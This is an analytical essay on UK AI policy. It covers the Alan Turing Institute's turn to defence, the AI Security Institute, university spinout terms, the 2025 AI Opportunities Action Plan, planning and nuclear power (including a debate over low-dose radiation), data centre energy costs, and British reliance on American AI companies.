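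Chalmers quotes Hall and Lawrence as signs that academics have not learned from their mistakes. Their remarks don't address the evidence about the institute. But they have a point about who should advise the government instead, since people from large AI companies have their own interests. Air Street made a similar point in 2023, when it urged regulators to hire their own experts.

### From Kyle's letter to a new mission

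Calls to replace the institute had started before Chalmers wrote. Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory* (2023) reported that Tony Blair and William Hague wanted a new laboratory in its place. In July 2025, the Centre for British Progress said the government should dismantle and rebuild the institute, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025). That month Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the institute by letter to close most of its research programmes and concentrate on defence and national security.

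Chalmers argued in UnHerd in August that Kyle had little power to enforce this. Ministers did not choose the institute's chief executive or chair, and had no say in its strategy. Most of the power lay with EPSRC, and Chalmers wrote that a 2017 law stopped ministers from interfering in funding decisions once they had approved UKRI's strategy. The law in fact lets ministers attach conditions to UKRI's money and direct how it allocates funds, though they must have regard to the principle that experts should judge individual research proposals.

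By then staff had complained to the Charity Commission about a "toxic internal culture", and the institute's leaders had told employees they had no plans to change its focus. Chalmers thought the chances of turning it into a defence technology institute were "slim, and receding further".

This forecast soon looked too pessimistic. Three weeks later Innes announced they would leave, as the institute prepared to "step up" its defence work, according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025). Kyle lost the technology post in a reshuffle the same month, but the institute still looked set to focus on defence, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025).

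Some academics disliked the change. Harin Sellahewa, a computing professor at the University of Buckingham, warned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that the Alan Turing Institute CEO* that it could exclude many researchers and limit the institute's effect on society's most pressing problems. In October, the institute's new programme still included environment and health alongside defence, according to Horton (2025) in *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities*.

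A midterm review in April 2026 found the institute's science excellent, but its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, published by the institute's funder, UKRI, backed the review panel's call for a single mission built around national resilience, security and defence, and asked for a plan by September. Chalmers had been wrong about the outcome, but he was roughly right about how it would come about. He had written that the government's best hope was for EPSRC to run out of patience.

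The new head, George Williamson, previously ran the government unit that builds gadgets for British spy agencies. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) describes an October interview in which Williamson said national resilience would now be the institute's main focus. He said the institute could not match the budgets of the big AI companies but could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups. He also warned that "political and commercial pressures" could cost Britain access to foreign systems. Stan connects this warning with June 2026, when the US government temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models. Two weeks after the interview, the institute advertised for a *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, at £96,000 to £115,000 a year.

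On 30 November 2026, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* reported that a review had found "positive progress". The institute is doing much better than Chalmers expected in August 2025, but it may still suffer from everythingism, since Williamson's version of resilience includes both protecting critical systems and spotting state-backed disinformation, and building models for start-ups is a separate job.

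### Defence work and the AI Security Institute

Chalmers always exempted the institute's defence and security programme from his criticism. The programme had its own staff and research agenda, and worked directly with the intelligence agencies. Its most visible part is the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), which gives specific advice on subjects such as semiconductors and has found that AI-generated disinformation had little effect on elections. A security researcher at Google DeepMind called it "the best bit of Turing".

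The investigation's one firm proposal is that if the government rethinks the institute, it should keep CETaS, possibly as a sister organisation to the AI Security Institute. Chalmers credits the team's success partly to having fewer academics, but the team also had a clear purpose and customers who wanted its work, and either of those could matter more.

In UnHerd, Chalmers cited a parliamentary committee that found "a gap between rhetoric and reality" in the Ministry of Defence's use of AI, with few applications getting past small experiments. Chalmers thought a well-funded institute outside the ministry might do better. But the committee was criticising the ministry's failure to put AI into use, and a new research body would not fix that unless the armed forces bought what it made. Britain already has a government defence laboratory, Dstl, which stayed in public hands when ministers broke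 up and partly privatised its predecessor in 2001. Chalmers regrets that break-up but does not say how a new institute would work with Dstl.

The AI Security Institute is the clearest example of a public AI body that Chalmers likes. Chalmers says ministers founded it because they were dissatisfied with the universities' advice and wanted to be closer to the leading companies' work. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes its purpose as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

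It does this mainly by testing models. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In mid-2026 its researchers also showed that common tests can give a misleading picture of what AI agents can do by limiting how much compute the agents may use. Chalmers thinks the Turing Institute should have been giving ministers this kind of technical information.

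AISI has also hired people who have worked at AI companies. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind to become a research director at AISI, and wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that they had never worked anywhere so uniformly full of people who took AI seriously. Irving is now leaving for family reasons and will start a nonprofit in California. Any British public body will find it hard to keep such people.

Chalmers called the founding of the AI Security Institute one of several "welcome signs" that academia was losing influence over policy. They also criticised senior academics for dismissing AI safety research as ideology without engaging with its substance. These views suggest that Chalmers thinks the risks are real. Air Street opposed a separate AI law but wanted Britain to support independent testing of frontier models. Opposing precautionary law is compatible with wanting the state to fund safety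 research. Whether the AI Security Institute should also have legal powers is a separate question.

### University spinouts

Air Street had its own dispute with universities over the companies their researchers start. A university usually owns the inventions its staff make, so a researcher who wants to build a company around one needs the university's permission. In return, the university often asks for shares in the company.

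A large university stake at the start can cause problems for years. Suppose a university takes 25% and the company then sells a fifth of its equity to investors in each of three funding rounds. The founders' share falls from 75% to about 38%. If the university had taken 10%, they would still have about 46%. Investors worry that founders with small stakes will lose motivation, and that a large shareholder who contributes little after the company is founded makes it harder to fund.

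Founders struggled to judge whether an offer was fair, because universities rarely published their terms. Nathan Benaich of Air Street set up Spinout.fyi, a public database where founders could submit their deal terms. The submissions suggested that British universities took much larger stakes than American ones. Founders with bad deals had more reason to take part, which weakens this evidence. Equity is also only one part of a deal, and a university that takes fewer shares may ask for higher royalties. Air Street also had an interest, because smaller university stakes leave more for founders and investors.

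Even so, policy moved in the direction Air Street wanted. Oxford had already cut its usual share from 50% to 20% in 2021. In November 2023 Irene Tracey, Oxford's vice-chancellor, and the investor Andrew Williamson published an independent review for the government. They recommended that universities take 10% or less in fields such as software and 10–25% in the life sciences, where inventions usually need more university support. The government accepted their recommendations but did not pass a law to enforce them. It is hard to say how much Spinout.fyi contributed, since other investors and founders were making the same complaints.

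Public funding for the university offices that negotiate these deals may change next. Salmon and Coe (2026) report in *A suite of changes to Research England funding, unpacked* that Research England has begun a substantial consultation on the future of the Higher Education Innovation Fund, which helps pay for those offices.

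## The 2025 Action Plan and the obstacles to building

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), by Matt Clifford, gave the state a long list of things to build, buy and fund, including some that Air Street thought the state did badly. Clifford set three aims: better foundations (compute, data, skilled people and regulation), faster adoption of AI, and British companies at the frontier. He admitted that nobody knows what AI will look like in ten years, but judged investing too little to be much riskier than investing too much.

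### What Clifford recommended

The best-known target is a twentyfold increase by 2030 in the AI Research Resource, the public computers that researchers and start-ups can use for AI. Clifford expected each pound spent on chips in 2030 to buy about eight times as much computing power, so twenty times the capacity would require roughly two and a half times the spending on chips. But he also assumed that AI's compute requirements would grow fourfold every year, or about a thousandfold over five years. On those numbers, public capacity would fall far behind the frontier even if the government hit the target. The resource could still train useful scientific models, and Clifford wanted programme directors who could give large amounts of computing power to a few projects instead of dividing it among many.

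Private companies would own most of the compute in Britain. To attract them, Clifford proposed AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get faster planning approval and help with clean power. Good candidates were places that already had energy capacity, such as former industrial towns. Clifford suggested starting with Culham, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority.

In public services, departments would look for promising uses of AI, run quick pilots and expand the successful ones nationwide. Officials would release small sums quickly, add checks only as a contract grew, and pay start-ups for each bidding round they got through. Technical staff would earn at least 75% of the private-sector rate. Air Street had complained about procurement and civil service pay.

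Clifford wanted a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, that could invest directly in British companies and help them get compute, data and foreign staff. He modelled it on Japan's industry ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s. Air Street had advised Clifford against this kind of direct investment.

Clifford was closer to the firm on regulation. The plan keeps the sectoral approach and pays for regulators to learn about AI. If regulators still held back innovation, Clifford thought ministers might create a central body that could license pilot products despite sectoral rules. He also thought it essential to clarify quickly how the government would regulate frontier models, which ministers have still not done.

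Chalmers' only known comment on the plan is about its recommendation on the Alan Turing Institute, in which Clifford asked the government to consider the institute's "full potential". In the investigation that Muffett reposted, Chalmers reads this as code for saying that the institute was not doing its job, and calls Clifford too diplomatic to say so openly. That reading is plausible, but it covers one recommendation out of 50 and doesn't show what Chalmers thinks of the compute target or of a state fund for AI companies.

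### Planning, and how France built 40 reactors

In its 2023 essay on AI regulation, Air Street Press blamed the planning system for Britain's missing infrastructure, housing shortages and lack of laboratory space. It drew on the work of Sam Dumitriu, a campaigner for planning reform, who had documented assessments that run to tens of thousands of pages and ministerial policy statements that no longer match the law. Objectors can then delay a project through consultations and court challenges. The application for the Lower Thames Crossing, a road tunnel east of London, was even longer than the assessments the essay described, at more than 350,000 pages.

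The essay did not discuss data centres, but they need planning permission, as do the power lines and power stations that supply them.

Chalmers' signed work is about the power stations. *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité* (Works in Progress, 2025) explains how France went from 15 reactors in commercial operation to 55 during the 1980s. The French programme started badly because the atomic energy commission wanted a reactor suited to making weapons plutonium, while the state electricity company, EDF, wanted cheap power. EDF concluded that an American design, the pressurised water reactor, would be 20–30% cheaper. President de Gaulle had insisted on a French design, but his successor, Georges Pompidou, let EDF switch in 1970. Three years later an oil embargo hit France, which relied on imported oil for 70% of its energy. The prime minister, Pierre Messmer, responded with a mass building programme,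 and EDF ordered 16 reactors in 1974 alone.

EDF had a list of pre-screened sites. It ordered reactors in bulk to a standard design and saved engineers' improvements for the next series. New reactors took about six years. Because the manufacturer, Framatome, had years of orders ahead of it, it could invest in a factory for heavy components and a press that made four or five identical pressure-vessel shells a year. In the 1970s, French reactors cost a third to a half as much as new American ones, excluding interest.

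Chalmers also credits local taxes. Towns that hosted reactors could tax them, so residents of Avoine, near the Chinon plant, paid a local residential tax of 0.1%, compared with a regional average of 12%. Mayors in these towns began lobbying for new reactors. In Britain, the local council collects business rates from a new power station but sends most of the money to central government.

Britain could not copy all of this. EDF and government experts set safety standards in near-total secrecy, EDF did not have to assess the environmental impact of individual sites before 1979, and opponents had few ways to challenge a reactor in court. Chalmers leaves the secrecy out of the lessons and recommends a single buyer, simpler regulation, a local supply chain, reactors built in fleets and visible benefits for people living nearby. Chalmers also acknowledges that France built more than it needed, because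 Messmer's planners expected electricity demand to grow by 7% a year and it had flattened by the mid-1980s.

AI comes up only in the essay's last paragraph, where Chalmers writes that France is well placed to attract data centres because of its grid. The essay's example, awkwardly for Britain, is Fluidstack, a British AI cloud company that cited nuclear power when it announced a supercomputer in France.

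### The dispute over low doses of radiation

Chalmers' other nuclear essay, which does not mention AI, is about why reactors became so expensive in most rich countries. Chalmers largely blames the linear no-threshold model, under which every dose of radiation adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size, and the harm accumulates. Ten doses of 1 millisievert would then carry the same risk as a single dose of 10, about what a patient gets from a CT scan. If no dose is safe, regulators always have a reason to push doses lower. The international principle is to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". In Britain, the regulator can require any measure unless it judges the cost "grossly disproportionate".

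Chalmers' main British example is a reactor that GE Hitachi wanted to build in Wales. Over four and a half years, the Office for Nuclear Regulation demanded changes, including filters on every heating and ventilation duct in the reactor and turbine buildings. The company calculated that the changes would reduce radiation exposure by 0.0001 millisieverts a year, about the dose from eating a banana.

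The example shows how far a regulator can take caution, but it does not explain why Wales has no new reactor. The regulator approved the design in December 2017. Hitachi pulled out in 2020, after it failed to agree financing with the government.

Chalmers' scientific case starts with the model's origins in Hermann Muller's experiments, which exposed fruit flies to doses far above anything found near a power station. Biologists later learned that cells can repair damaged DNA, even when both strands break. In parts of Kerala in India, natural radiation reaches 30–35 millisieverts a year, compared with a world average of about 2.4, and Chalmers reports that researchers have found no excess cancer there. Chalmers also cites 10,000 people in Taiwan who lived in flats built with radioactive steel and had lower overall cancer rates than the general population, but leaves out that follow-up studies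 of these residents found more leukaemia at higher doses.

The main opposing evidence comes from nuclear workers. The largest study, INWORKS, covers France, Britain and the United States. In its 2023 update in the BMJ, David Richardson and colleagues analysed 309,932 workers, of whom 28,089 had died of solid cancers. The death rate from these cancers rose by 52% per gray of cumulative dose, with a 90% confidence interval of 27% to 77%. A gray is about 1,000 millisieverts for this kind of radiation, far more than almost any worker receives. For someone who accumulated 20 millisieverts over a career, the rate would be about 1% higher. When the researchers looked only at doses below 100 milligrays, the estimated effect per gray roughly doubled.

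An earlier INWORKS analysis also found an increase, of 47% per gray (interval 18% to 79%), according to the review *How Does Environmental and Occupational Exposure Contribute to Carcinogenesis*. In *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, Haylock, Gillies and colleagues (2018) followed 167,003 British workers for an average of 32 years and found an increase of 28% per sievert (6% to 53%). Many of the British workers are in both studies, so the two results are not independent.

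Chalmers thinks the comparison group in INWORKS is misleading, and this may be partly right. Workers with the lowest doses, 0–5 milligrays, often had desk jobs and probably led healthier lives. Risk jumps by 6% in the next group up and then, on Chalmers' reading, does not rise again until 300 milligrays, whereas a linear effect should rise steadily with dose. The researchers adjusted for socioeconomic status, and leaving out lung cancer made only a modest difference, which counts against smoking as the explanation. But they had no smoking records for individual workers, and an unusually healthy comparison group could also explain why the effect looks stronger at low doses.

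Their other complaint, that the study subtracts natural background radiation, is weaker. Differences in background radiation would produce a false trend only if they correlated with workplace doses.

The dispute is unlikely to end soon. *Updated Mortality Analysis of SELTINE, the French Cohort of Nuclear Workers, 1968–2014* treats how dose relates to cancer below 100 milligrays as an open question. In the comments at Works in Progress, a reader who claimed to have been secretary to a British government committee on radiation risk called the essay "bad science" and cited the consensus of radiation protection bodies. A reply, apparently from Chalmers, attributed that consensus to inertia and the difficulty of proving a negative.

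The argument about cost holds even if the linear model is true. If the INWORKS estimate holds at every dose, someone who received an extra 0.0001 millisieverts a year for 60 years would face a cancer death rate about three parts in a million higher. Expensive filters would still be a bad way to save lives. Several commenters similarly argued that the real mistake is trying to shrink a tiny risk whatever the cost.

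Chalmers apparently replied that this attitude was probably inevitable once regulators accepted the linear model. But the European Atomic Energy Community, of which France was a founding member, adopted the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle in 1980, and France still brought 40 reactors into operation that decade. How strictly a regulator applies the principle seems to matter more than the theory behind it.

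### What the government has delivered

In January 2026 the UK government reported that it had met its commitments on 38 of Clifford's 50 recommendations. Many of the achievements in its update, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), consist of launching, funding or designating something, so the count is a better measure of activity than of results.

Public compute has gone fairly well. The Isambard-AI supercomputer opened in Bristol in July 2025, and the government has committed £2 billion to the twentyfold target. It also planned to increase supercomputer capacity at Cambridge sixfold by spring 2026. Adoption is patchier. AI now assists with a third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans, but a tool that summarises council meetings had reached only 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities. The government is also trying an AI tool that it hopes will halve the time planning officials take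 to process simple applications.

The government credited its five Growth Zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. These must mostly be promises, because companies have built very little so far. Developers won approval for nearly £10 billion of British data centres in 2025 and built less than £1 billion, according to Electric Insights' *Britain's AI ambitions depend on the grid*. Some of this gap is normal, since a large data centre takes years to build. But the gap is also evidence against the view that planning is the main obstacle, because these projects already had permission.

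Energy looks like the bigger constraint. OpenAI has paused Stargate UK, the planned centrepiece of the Growth Zone in North East England, partly because of energy costs. It did so even though the UK government had promised faster grid connections and targeted price support in a November 2025 policy paper, and the North East was one of two areas due to get energy discounts. The government has also placed a Growth Zone near the small modular reactors planned for North Wales, but the reactors will not produce power before the 2030s.

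The 2026 programmes for start-ups and chips follow Clifford's proposals closely. He had suggested that the state promise in advance to buy from young companies, and ministers did this for chips in June. James Wise, a venture capitalist at Balderton Capital, chairs the £500 million Sovereign AI fund, and his appointment partly answers Air Street's doubts about officials picking companies. The unit's early projects were small and scientific, including £8 million for a dataset to help with drug discovery. It will take years to see whether the fund's investments were good ones.

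### Household bills and climate targets

The largest new data centres would use a lot of electricity. Those planned at Elsham in Lincolnshire and Cambois in Northumberland would each have a capacity of around one gigawatt, according to an opinion piece published by Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site. Britain's peak electricity demand in August was 30 gigawatts.

Zhou and Zou, in *Data centres, electricity costs and regional energy equity*, argue that who pays for the extra power stations, cables and backup supply is becoming the central question for policymakers. If network companies spread the cost over all their customers, households will help pay for data centres whether or not they benefit. Electricity discounts for data centres make this harder to avoid, although they may save money in places like Scotland, which often has more wind power than the grid can carry south.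 The objection is to how the expansion is funded, so a government could accept it, charge data centres the full cost of connecting them, and still want as many as possible. Some companies would then build elsewhere, as the pause of Stargate UK suggests.

The climate objection goes further. The Context piece accuses technology companies of wanting new gas-fired power because they will not wait for a grid connection, and Electric Insights warns that data centres could make it harder for Britain to meet its 2030 clean power target and its carbon budgets. Data centres would also compete for electricity with heat pumps and electric cars. People who put the carbon budgets first may want fewer data centres until there is enough clean power, so they dispute the goal of building more, at least for this decade. A French-style nuclear programme would be a good long-term answer, but even at the French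 pace no reactor ordered now would be running by 2030.

### Dependence on American companies

Some doubt that a country of Britain's size can compete at the frontier. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) predicts that by 2030 only a few countries will have the money, chips and electricity needed to lead in AI. If Britain is not one of them, Clifford's hope of national champions at the frontier is unrealistic. That would not affect the case for using AI in hospitals and councils, which does not depend on who built the model.

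Adoption does depend on being allowed to use the model. Hazell's *UK Sovereign AI* (2026) describes how Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer in the world in June 2026, days after launching them. The US Commerce Department had used export controls to force the withdrawal, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models came back on 1 July, less than three weeks later. Successful adoption would increase the damage from a longer interruption, because British public services would rely more on such models.

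The state already relies heavily on American suppliers. UKTN's *The UK's AI future depends on more than compute* (2026) puts UK government contracts with large US technology companies at an estimated £8 billion. More data centres in Britain would not have helped in June if they ran models that Washington could withdraw. They would be more useful as a fallback if they could run open models, which may be less capable but which no foreign government can switch off.

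Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommends something similar. It proposes that NATO allies adopt common cloud standards, so that no country is stuck with one supplier, and that the Sovereign AI fund back open-source work with European and Commonwealth partners. Clifford would probably share the aim, since he wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". The disagreement is over how far to rely on American companies to achieve it. Growth Zones carry the same risk on a smaller scale. The one in the North East lost its main project, at least for now, when a single American company changed its plans.
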